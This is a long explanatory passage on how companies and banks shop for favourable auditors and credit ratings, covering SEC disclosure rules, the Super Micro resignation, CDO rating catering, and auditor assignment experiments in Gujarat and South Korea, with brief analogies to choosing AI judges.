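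Companies must report disagreements even if they settled them to the auditor's satisfaction. This matters because disputes over accounting methods rarely reach a published opinion. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts do not meet the filing requirements if the auditor rejects them, gives no opinion, or approves them "except for" a departure from accounting rules. The SEC treats such a filing as late, and the company can lose access to a quicker procedure for selling new shares. So a company whose auditor objects to its accounting has to give way or find another auditor before the report comes out. That is probably why Lennox found so few qualified opinions and refusals to give an opinion in his American data, and no rejections.

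The SEC accepts a going-concern opinion as long as the company explains its difficulties and any plan to overcome them. The manual also limits how far an auditor can soften the opinion, which must use the words "substantial doubt" and can't state its conclusion conditionally.

Item 304 also covers accounting disputes. Suppose a company wants to count a $30 million sale in this year's revenue, its auditor insists that it belongs in next year's, and the company switches to an auditor that accepts this year. If the amount is material, the company must describe the dispute again when it publishes its accounts and state what they would have shown under the former auditor's method. This makes the company publish the rejected auditor's verdict, which Lennox had to estimate. The requirement applies only where there was a reportable disagreement or event, and it suits accounting methods better than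 going-concern opinions, which usually leave the figures unchanged.

### What the SEC added in 1988

In a 1985 speech to accountants, an SEC official said the agency believed opinion shopping was increasing. The year before, 523 public companies had changed auditors, 75% more than in 1981, although competition among audit firms probably explained most of those changes.

In April 1988, the SEC issued a release on auditor changes and "potential opinion shopping situations". It described opinion shopping as a search for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that helps the company reach its reporting goals, even though the treatment might make its accounts less reliable. A company that sincerely believes its auditor is wrong does not fit this description, but its filing would look much the same as an opinion shopper's.

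The release added a requirement to disclose earlier consultations with the new auditor. Without it, a company could get a favourable answer from another firm, hire that firm and truthfully report no disagreement with its old auditor, because it had never raised the question there. Now the company must describe the new auditor's views, file any written advice, and say whether it consulted the former auditor on the same issue and, if so, what that auditor thought. The release also introduced a category called reportable events, which covers cases where an auditor leaves with serious doubts before any formal disagreement has arisen.

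The consultation rule covers only the firm the company hires. A company that asks five firms about a transaction and hires the one with the most convenient answer has to report only its consultation with that firm. Investors don't learn that it consulted four others, or what they said. If all five firms side with the current auditor, the company can keep that auditor and report nothing.

The SEC also needed to learn when a company changed auditors without filing the required report. Coulson (1988), in *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, describes asking the accounting profession, as the SEC's chief accountant, to require departing auditors to alert the agency if they knew a filing was missing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA (1988), replied that it had asked a committee to consider a broader rule, under which auditors would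 notify the SEC every time they left a client. The broader rule became the practice, and *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants*, an internal SEC review (Stachnik, 2003), notes that departing auditors had to send a letter to both the company and the SEC's chief accountant. The company then had five business days to file, which the SEC shortened to four in its 2004 release, *Additional Form 8–K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date*.

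Auditors now also have a duty close to Coulson's original request. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of public companies. According to the PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*, an audit firm has 30 days to file a special report on certain events, including its departure from an audit when the company has not made the required SEC filing.

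### What the new auditor must ask the old one

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, a standard on changes of auditor, the new auditor should question the old one and weigh the answers before finally accepting the job. It has to ask about management's honesty, disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, any warnings about fraud or weak internal controls, the company's dealings with related parties, and why the old auditor thinks the company is switching.

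The old auditor needs the company's permission to answer the new auditor's questions. If the company refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider what the refusal implies. If the company agrees, the old auditor should reply promptly and fully. If it holds something back, for instance because of a lawsuit, it must say that its answer is limited. A company can't hide an auditor from the next one by dismissing it before the audit is finished, because the standard also covers auditors that started an audit but did not complete it.

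When several firms are competing for the work, the standard does not require the old auditor to be available to talk until the company has chosen one of them. The company can therefore compare the bidders' attitudes before any of them has heard the old auditor's side. Both auditors must keep their conversation confidential, so the new auditor may learn that its client was shopping, accept the job anyway, and tell nobody.

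The PCAOB enforces this standard. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly* describes a case involving Gridsum, a Chinese software company. Gridsum hired Marcum Asia in June 2018 to audit three years of accounts, then replaced it with another firm before the audit was finished. Marcum Asia gave the new firm its draft working papers without an agreement on how they could be used. The breach concerned paperwork, so the case provides little evidence of whether new auditors ask hard questions or act on the answers.

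### Second opinions without a change of auditor

A company can also shop without leaving its auditor, by getting another firm to endorse its preferred accounting and using that endorsement to pressure the auditor. The PCAOB's *AS 6105* applies when an outside accountant advises on how a company should account for a specific transaction, or on what opinion an auditor might give its accounts. The outside accountant should first consult the company's auditor, again with management's permission, and find out whether the auditor has reached a different conclusion or is already in dispute with management.

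The standard also prohibits accountants from writing reports on hypothetical transactions. Otherwise a company could leave its name out of the question, and the outside accountant could not know that another auditor had already said no.

The standard still allows an honest second opinion, since the second accountant can disagree with the first after hearing the facts and the first one's view. But spoken advice falls under the standard only if the second accountant concludes that the company intends to treat it as an important factor in its decision. The ban on hypothetical cases covers only written reports, so an informal phone call about an unnamed company could fall outside both rules.

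The audit committee may also learn that management sought a second opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1301*, if an auditor has a concern about a significant matter and knows that management has consulted other accountants about it, the auditor should give the committee its own view.

### Control by the audit committee

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, stock exchanges can list a company only if a committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees its auditor, and resolves disagreements between the auditor and managers. A finance director who wants a more lenient auditor therefore has to persuade people who don't report to him and who have their own reasons to be careful. Lennox cites court cases holding committee members to a higher standard than other outside directors, including a 1996 case in which the plaintiffs accused a committee of being "wilfully blind" in its oversight of the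 auditor.

The Act's audit committee requirement has two weaknesses as a barrier to opinion shopping. It applies only to companies listed on an exchange, so it leaves out many of the smallest public companies, which are the most likely to face going-concern doubts. Committee members may also share the managers' wish for a clean opinion, since they often own shares and may worry about the company's survival.

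The Act has probably made the disclosure of audit committee approval in auditor-change filings less useful. In the 1990s a company could dismiss its auditor without the committee's approval, and Lennox found that dismissals fitting the shopping pattern had this approval much less often. When the committee had not approved, the company either named another decision-maker in the filing, usually the full board, or did not identify one. Now that the audit committee of a listed company makes the decision, nearly every filing should report its approval, regardless of its members' views on the change.

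### Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, filed an unusually informative report under Item 4.01 on October 30, 2024. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had resigned on Thursday, October 24, and the company filed on the last day allowed. Investors traded its shares on the three trading days in between without knowing about the resignation.

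EY was still working on its first audit of the company and had not issued an opinion, so the filing had no unfavourable EY opinion to report. It did describe a dispute that began in late July, when EY raised concerns about governance, internal controls and whether the company was telling it everything it needed to know. The board appointed a special committee to investigate, and what EY learned during the investigation increased its doubts. EY said in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on representations from management and the audit committee, and was unwilling to be associated with the accounts. This wording closely follows one of the reportable events in Item 304.

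Super Micro said in the same filing that it disagreed with EY's decision to resign, that the investigation was still under way, and that it did not expect to have to correct its past accounts. Its shares fell by about a third that day.

In November the company hired BDO, a smaller firm. In December the special committee reported finding no evidence of misconduct and said the facts did not support EY's conclusions. BDO approved the accounts in February 2025 but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. Someone who saw only BDO's opinion on the accounts would not have known that another auditor had refused to be associated with them. The filing doesn't establish which firm was right, particularly because BDO had the results of an investigation that EY did not wait for.

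The auditor left against the company's wishes, so this was not opinion shopping. But the case shows how much a filing can reveal when the auditor is willing to put its reasons in writing. An auditor dismissed before it has formed a firm view has much less to report.

### What most filings reveal

Most filings are far less informative. A blog run by PLI, a legal-education organisation, gives a typical example from 2008. A company hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) on September 8, reported no disagreements or reportable events, and stated that it had not consulted PwC beforehand on any of the matters Item 304 covers. A company that had sounded out three other firms would have written the same thing as one that had sounded out none. The company then repeated the news in its annual report, which PLI calls an error because a routine change belongs only in the Form 8-K. An investor who reads only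 annual reports could therefore miss a change of auditor.

Companies seldom say why they changed auditors, since nothing requires them to. Only about a fifth of the dismissals in Lennox's American data came with a reason. He also had to exclude filings that did not say whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed, and others in which the company and the auditor disagreed on this point. Companies continued to draft filings poorly after that. In January 2011 the SEC published clarifications, many of them on points its staff frequently had to raise with companies, according to *SEC Issues New CDIs Regarding Changes in Accountants* (2011), an alert from the CAQ, an audit industry body. Cooley still warns companies against vague wording.

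The plain facts in a filing, such as the date of the change, are more useful than the company's explanations. Lennox cites Schwartz and Soo (1996), who argue that companies changing auditors early in the financial year tend to have good reasons and those changing late tend to have bad ones. The opinion shopping found by Lennox, and by Newton and colleagues, fits this pattern. A company that is shopping for an opinion has good reason to wait, so it can choose its explanation more freely than its date.

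The filing also shows whether the former auditor recently gave a going-concern opinion. Jong-Hag Choi, who recommended the predicted-opinion model to regulators, told the American Accounting Association that less sophisticated investors can be more careful with any company that changes auditors after receiving such an opinion. This rule would flag mostly the same companies as Lennox's American model. Many of those flags would be wrong, but applying the rule takes only a few minutes and one document. For wider searches, Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database* covers filings since 2000 and records whether the former auditor agreed with the company's account of the change.

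A company has to report a move to a separate audit firm in the same international network, but not a change of audit partner or office within one firm. Neither the office switches that Chen, Francis and Hou studied nor Enron's pressure on Arthur Andersen to remove Carl Bass would have required a filing.

### Does disclosure deter shopping?

Disclosure should deter shopping if investors punish companies for what they disclose. A 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, cited by Lennox, found that share prices fell significantly when a filing reported a disagreement with the former auditor. Managers who own shares or options would lose money too. But investors were probably reacting partly to the accounting problem behind the disagreement, which would have hurt the company eventually even if it had kept its auditor.

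As a rough calculation, suppose a going-concern opinion would cut a company's share price by 10%. Among the companies Lennox labelled as shopping, switching auditors lowered the chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. The switch would therefore be worth about 1.8% of the share price, and the penalty would have to exceed that to deter it. A filing that reported a serious disagreement could easily lower the share price by more than 1.8%, but a company can often avoid reporting one by dismissing its auditor before the two sides reach an open dispute, and the resulting filing might have almost no effect on the price.

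The evidence on whether the rules reduce shopping is mixed. Lennox found shopping in the United States eight to ten years after the 1988 release, despite disclosure rules much stricter than Britain's. The rules therefore didn't deter all shopping, but there might have been more without them. Chung and colleagues found that going-concern shopping fell after 2004 and then recovered. The rules can't explain these changes, because they stayed in force throughout. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without the duty to disclose, which would settle the question.

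Disclosure also makes switching harder for companies with good reasons to switch. Sidley, another law firm, advises companies to prepare for questions from investors and creditors, who may worry when a company loses its auditor. A company that leaves a mediocre auditor for a better one faces the same questions as a company shopping for a favorable opinion, and may decide to stay.

The disclosure rules also weaken a client's threat to leave. An auditor is in a better position to refuse a questionable accounting treatment if it knows that the client must disclose the change and that it will have a chance to tell the SEC what happened. This may prevent more bad opinions than the filings expose, but the effect would be hard to measure because a successful refusal leaves no public record.

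A company that keeps a lenient auditor has nothing to report under Item 4.01, and the cost of switching gives it one more reason to stay. The Korean evidence suggests that staying can do real harm, which these filings would not reveal.

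## Credit ratings and the preliminary ratings investors did not see

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a bond is to repay its buyers, with AAA as the top grade, and the seller usually pays for the grade. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a bank selling complex bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then buy only the ratings it liked. Finance researchers call this ratings shopping. A US company that changes auditors has to file a report, but a bank that turned down a rating had dismissed nobody and so had no change to report. An unfavourable verdict could therefore leave no public trace.

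### Free previews

Much of the evidence concerns collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. An investment bank creates a CDO by pooling mortgage bonds, company loans or other debts and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Income from the pool goes to the safest tranche first and the riskiest last. Buyers accept the lowest interest on AAA tranches, so the bank wants these to make up as much of the deal as possible. It therefore looks partly for an agency that will rate more of the deal AAA, such as 80% when a stricter agency would allow only 70%.

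Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, describe how banks sought the ratings they wanted. The bank proposed a structure to the agencies and stayed in close contact with their analysts. If an analyst objected, the bank could argue and selectively share what a rival agency had indicated. If it still didn't get the rating it wanted, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

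*Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), a press release reprinted by Mondo Visione, reports the New York attorney general's finding that rating agencies earned nothing for their initial reviews of bonds backed directly by home loans. Agencies collected a fee only if the bank chose them for the final rating, so banks could preview several agencies' assessments for free and hire the most generous.

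Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one CDO, a particularly questionable one. The bank went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings it wanted. Investors would have seen both ratings but not the refusal.

### How honest ratings become biased

Selection can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest, as Skreta and Veldkamp showed with a model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In the model, each agency estimates an asset's value without bias, meaning its errors average out to zero. The issuer sees the estimates and chooses which to publish, and investors take the published ones at face value.

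Suppose a bond is worth 90 and each agency's estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The higher of two independent estimates then averages 90.6, by the same arithmetic as for AI judges. If the bond is so complex that the standard deviation is 5, the higher of two averages 92.8, and the highest of three 94.2. Adding a competing agency makes the bias worse because the issuer has another estimate to choose from.

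An issuer sometimes prefers to publish the lower rating too, because a second rating makes investors surer of what they are buying and so willing to pay more. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the issuer loses little by publishing every rating. On complex assets, they may disagree so much that hiding the low rating is worth more to the issuer than the added certainty. In the model, issuers start shopping for ratings only when assets pass a certain level of complexity.

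Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings inflation appeared when it did. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, yet until shortly before the crisis agencies had upgraded bonds more often than they downgraded them, which would be unexpected if ratings had been inflated. The incentive to shop could have existed all along, but issuers had little to gain from shopping until banks began selling assets that were hard to value.

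The bias also depends on investors failing to account for selection. Griffin and colleagues cite a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt (2011) in which issuers must disclose which agencies they asked. Investors can then compare the number of ratings requested with the number published and infer what the asset is worth, so shopping does not harm them.

### Telling shopping from catering

A rating agency that expects to lose a deal may loosen its standard to keep it, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. Suppose S&P's model supports a AAA rating for 70% of a deal and Moody's model supports 80%. If S&P keeps to its standard, the bank must accept 70% or drop S&P. If S&P caters, it finds reasons to approve a AAA share close to 80%.

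Publishing rejected ratings would expose the first kind of case but not the second, because an agency that has given in to an issuer has no rejected rating to publish. The same distinction applies to AI evaluation. An evaluation vendor hoping for repeat business could lose fees by failing a system, while a judge model has no fee to lose.

Griffin and colleagues looked for patterns that would distinguish the two. If agencies keep to their standards, a AAA tranche rated by both S&P and Moody's has passed two real tests, and should do better than a tranche with only one rating, which may have been refused a second AAA. They checked this on 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Investors demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals with only one of the two ratings, so they evidently trusted the second test.

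They were wrong. Deals with one of the two ratings had only 0.37 times the odds of an "event of default", a formal breach of the deal's terms, as deals with both, after allowing for the type of deal, its year and its interest rate. This counts against pure shopping, but deals with a single rater made up only 11% of the sample, and most of the difference came from 2006 and 2007. Banks may also have sought two ratings for their weaker deals because those were harder to sell.

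The two agencies almost never disagreed in public. Among tranches that both rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value. Part of that agreement could come from shopping, since the data would not include an agency's refusal to give AAA if the bank kept it hidden. Griffin and colleagues collected the agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs that both had rated. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would cluster together differed by 57%. In the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA tranches whose sizes differed by an average of 6% of the whole deal. For comparison, the lowest tranches, which absorb losses first, may be only 2% to 5% of a CDO.

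The agencies reached the same grades from quite different assumptions by departing from their own models, and they tended to depart toward the competitor's model. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P gave a AAA rating to a tranche about 7 points larger than its own model allowed. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its own model by about 3.5 points.

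That pattern is weaker evidence of catering than it looks. The researchers calculated each departure by subtracting the agency's own model output from the actual size of the tranche, and subtracted the same output to calculate the gap between the two models. Any error in reconstructing that output would push both figures in the same direction and exaggerate the link. S&P also approved smaller tranches than its own model allowed when Moody's model was stricter, which an agency seeking business has no reason to do. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks may have designed deals around Moody's model, leaving S&P to approve whatever size resulted.

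The deals' later downgrades are more persuasive evidence. S&P's odds of downgrading a deal further rose by 93% for each standard deviation of upward departure from its model, and Moody's by 32% to 42%. If the agencies had departed from their models for good reasons, such as a skilled manager whom the model ignores, the departures should not have predicted trouble. S&P also tended to downgrade a deal further than Moody's did if S&P had started with the more pessimistic view of the underlying debts. Once the business pressure had gone, both agencies moved back towards their models' original results.

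Catering is therefore the better explanation for CDOs, but agencies cater only because banks can shop. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the inquiry that banks were willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal. If such threats usually worked, banks would have rejected few ratings, even if the agencies were under heavy pressure. None of these tests included preliminary ratings that banks had discarded, so they cannot show how often this happened.

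Evidence from other markets is mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that asset-backed securities with a single rating performed worse, as expected under pure shopping. But that research studied the securities inside CDOs, not the CDO tranches, and its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. For corporate bonds, they report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found inflated ratings after a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, but no support for shopping. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) found some signs of shopping among bonds near the boundary between investment grade and riskier debt, where an additional favourable rating can change how investors treat the bond.

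### Charging for previews and listing them

In June 2008, S&P, Moody's and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their work whether or not the bank chose them. They also agreed to publish information about every deal that banks submitted for initial review, so that investors could tell when a bank had consulted an agency but not used it. These terms covered only bonds backed by riskier home loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, and the agreement ran for 42 months.

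Cuomo's agreement with the rating agencies never got a real test. CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies* reports that the market had already collapsed and that the agencies said they were not rating new bonds of this kind. The agreement had expired by the time Cuomo's successor began to examine whether the agencies had complied, and an official told CBS that there seemed to have been little effort to monitor it.

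The fee would probably have been a weak deterrent anyway. Griffin and colleagues estimate that a second AAA rating added about $1.5 million to the price of an average CDO, compared with a typical rating fee of $500,000. A bank could pay one agency in full for a rating it never used, pay another for the one it used, and still gain more than it spent.

The European Union introduced a similar disclosure duty in 2009, in Regulation 1060/2009. Agencies must publish information about the structured products that issuers submit for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if no contract for a final rating follows. A 2013 amendment extended this duty to other kinds of debt, and it is still in force. Investors can therefore learn that an agency looked at a deal, but the agency is not clearly required to publish the grade it would have given. An investor who sees that the issuer approached three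 agencies and used two can suspect that the third was less favourable, though the issuer may have found it too expensive.

### The disclosure rule the SEC proposed

The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) went further and would have made issuers reveal the ratings they rejected. An issuer that used a rating to sell bonds in a registered offering would have had to disclose every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies for the same class of bonds, and any final rating it had obtained but not used. Preliminary ratings would have included ranges, spoken hints, ratings obtained by an underwriter, and ratings of a general structure with no particular loans in it yet. The issuer would have had to disclose a preliminary rating even if the bond changed before the final rating.

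The proposal had two large gaps. It exempted preliminary ratings from the agency that later issued the final one, because the SEC feared that disclosure would discourage useful discussion between agencies and issuers. The rule would therefore not have required disclosure when an agency moved from 70% to 80% under pressure, and it would have missed almost all catering. The proposal also applied only to registered offerings, so it would not have covered the CDOs that banks sold through private placements.

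The SEC seems never to have adopted the proposal. Its list of 2009 proposals links another proposal to the final rule that followed, but shows no final rule for this one.

### Letting other agencies rate the deal

The SEC did adopt changes to Rule 17g-5, its rule on agencies' conflicts of interest. The bank has to give competing agencies the data behind a structured product so that they can publish ratings nobody has ordered, as Investment Executive reported at the time. In principle, an agency that the bank rejected could then publish its lower grade. Agencies had to comply from June 2, 2010, although the SEC temporarily exempted some deals by issuers outside the United States. The SEC amended the rule again in 2014.

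A rejected agency has little reason to use this right, since nobody pays for the unsolicited rating and the bank it embarrasses will choose the raters for the next deal. In a 2012 report to Congress, the SEC was still considering changes to the programme as one of three ways to get more accurate ratings, which suggests the programme had not solved the problem.

Weak evidence suggests that CDO ratings behaved differently after the crisis. In a student thesis, Owlett (2016) repeated parts of the earlier study on newer deals and found a sharp rise in the share with only one rating. Newer deals with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one. This reverses the earlier result and is what honest ratings would produce. But the agencies disagreed less often about AAA grades, which Owlett takes as a sign that banks had moved their shopping into informal conversations. The new rules might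 have caused some of these changes, but so might the agencies' damaged reputations or more cautious investors.

### A board to choose the raters

In 2010 the US Senate passed a more drastic proposal, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new structured product instead of letting the bank choose. Agencies could not have won the first rating by being lenient, so the plan addressed catering as well as shopping. Its success would have depended on how the board chose agencies and whether banks could offset an unwelcome first rating by buying better ones afterwards.

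The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, replaced the board with a requirement that the SEC study the idea and then create an assignment system by rule if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC published the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes the staff as wanting more research before any decision. The SEC has not created an assignment system, and banks in the United States still choose which agencies to pay.

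## Assigning auditors in Gujarat and South Korea

Senator Franken's board would have stopped banks from choosing who rated their bonds. The Indian state of Gujarat has tried the same idea with pollution auditors, and South Korea with the auditors of listed companies. The evidence from Gujarat is much stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment, but it concerns a simpler kind of audit.

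### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in their air emissions and waste water, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had some safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, for example, and the Board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

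But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results. An auditor known for leniency could also expect more business.

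### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
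- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, putting the differences on a common scale and averaging them. Because the differences kept their signs, random errors tended to cancel out, and the score mainly measured leniency, in the form of consistently understated readings.

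Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary system so the researchers could compare the two groups. The particulate figures in the table cover one air pollutant. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
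| All readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings under the ordinary system and about 5% under the reformed system, a fall of roughly 80%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. If the cluster had come from plants cleaning up only as far as the law required, it would have appeared in the repeat measurements too.

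Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some plants may have run cleaner on the day and misled an honest auditor. That can't explain much of the difference between the groups, because plants in the reformed system also knew when their auditor was coming.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, where the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor, so the improvement did not come just from assigning plants better auditors. AI judges have no fees to lose, so assigning them would help only by stopping developers from picking lenient ones.

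### Effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant.

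The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits gave plants little reason to cut pollution unless the Board was likely to act on them.

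Assigning auditors also made no significant difference to the share of plants that submitted no audit. That share was about 30% in each year, even though plants could be closed for not submitting one. Some said the rules did not apply to them.

### Four reforms at once

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors. All four reforms were in force when the researchers compared the two groups' reports with repeat measurements, and the sample was too small to test each reform separately.

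Assigned auditors already reported more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the first three reforms probably had some effect without the fourth. Reported pollution then jumped when accuracy pay began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants still in the ordinary system. This suggests repeat measurements can help even when the client chooses the auditor, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

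Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take both the flat fee and a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor may keep profiting from a reputation for leniency even when its work is checked. An auditor paid less than the measurements cost has a reason to skip them, no matter who chose it. This is a good case for adopting all the reforms together, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, because the experiment did not test smaller combinations.

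The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The benefit estimate relies on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does, and the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

Gujarat extended part of the reform to the whole state in 2015, after the High Court approved it. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that the Board had still not introduced independent repeat measurements and that its officials were checking the reports themselves.

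By 2019, Gujarat had random assignment and fixed fees but not the independent checks, a combination the experiment never tested. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports whether audits became more accurate across the state, so the 80% reduction can't be attributed to this version. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar reforms but did not adopt them. Unlike Gujarat, neither had a system of outside auditors to build on.

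In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors (rule 13). However, rule 3 also lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company they audit. If companies can use such an audit to meet a legal requirement, they will still be able to shop for auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also require a new agency to monitor auditors' performance, but do not specify repeat measurements. At the end of 2025, the ministry was still selecting that agency.

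### Six years of choice, three of assignment

South Korea adopted its system, called periodic designation, after a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept one designated by the Financial Services Commission for the next three years before it can choose again. Under Korea's rules in the 2000s, companies sometimes had to keep or replace an auditor, but they chose the replacement themselves.

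Some companies get a designated auditor without waiting six years. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* lists some of the 27 grounds for this, including three years of operating losses and plans to join the stock exchange. The newspaper reports that regulators designated auditors for 1,295 companies on these grounds in 2021. Between the two routes, more than half of audits had designated auditors.

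Korean companies still pay the auditor, and they have less power to negotiate when they can't choose another one. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views* reports that the average listed company's audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021. Duflo and colleagues had pointed out the risk that an assigned auditor that can set its own price may charge whatever the client will pay to avoid a bad report. Gujarat's flat fee prevented this.

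Bargaining power explains only part of the increase, because designated auditors also spend more hours on the work. Korea also changed other audit rules in the same reform. Korean companies vary widely, so a flat fee would pay auditors too little for complicated audits, and they might do those audits less thoroughly.

### Did Korean audits improve?

Studies disagree about whether periodic designation improved audits. Among those that found improvements, *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, by Kim and Kim, links designation to better financial reports, measured mainly by earnings smoothing, the use of accounting choices to make profits look steadier than they are. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean study, compared changes at designated companies with changes at others and also found an improvement.

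But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* found that audit quality fell on average at designated companies during the system's first three years. It improved only where the previous auditor had served for a long time, particularly six years or more.

Researchers can't repeat an audit the way the engineering colleges repeated a pollution reading, so they rely on indirect measures. One is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgements and that a statistical model can't explain. Low values suggest that managers have less freedom to adjust profits. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* describes a study that found a sharp fall in this measure after designation began. The measure would also fall if auditors were insisting on the most conventional accounting even when another treatment suited the business better, a possibility that companies raised as an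 objection.

The evidence from South Korea is therefore much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Designation probably made auditors more independent, and it coincided with a large rise in fees, but it is unclear whether the accounts became more accurate.

### Auditors who don't know the client

An assigned auditor may know less about the client or its industry than one the company would have chosen. The Gujarat experiment barely tests this objection because its auditors measured pollutants with standard equipment and procedures. A financial auditor, however, has to learn how a company earns its money and where its accounts could go wrong. In British research, Lennox found that reports were less accurate after a change of auditor because the new auditor knew less about the company. Some American companies that switched offices within an audit firm also seem to have been looking for expertise.

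The Korean study that found lower quality on average fits this explanation. Some knowledge of the client is lost with every change of auditor, while the gain in independence is probably largest when the old auditor has stayed for many years. The study suggests designating auditors only for companies that have kept the same one for at least six years, since the current rule also covers companies that have switched during that time. That would avoid some wasteful changes, but a company could then escape designation by changing auditors in the fifth year, perhaps to a more lenient one.

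Researchers who reviewed the Korean system found no significant difference in audit quality between the second and third years of designation, according to Asia Business Daily. If auditors' unfamiliarity with the company were still a serious problem in the second year, quality should have improved in the third. Auditors may learn most of what they need in the first year, or the improvement may be too small to detect. The result gives little support for the idea that an assigned auditor needs many years to become useful.

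Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where clients are complex, as South Korea does. Regulators could also assign auditors at random from those who know the industry, which would preserve more expertise than drawing from every licensed firm. In a specialised industry, though, the pool might contain only two or three firms, so a company could guess which auditor it would get. Losing expertise is less of a concern with AI judges that apply a fixed rubric, since they don't need years to learn a client's business.

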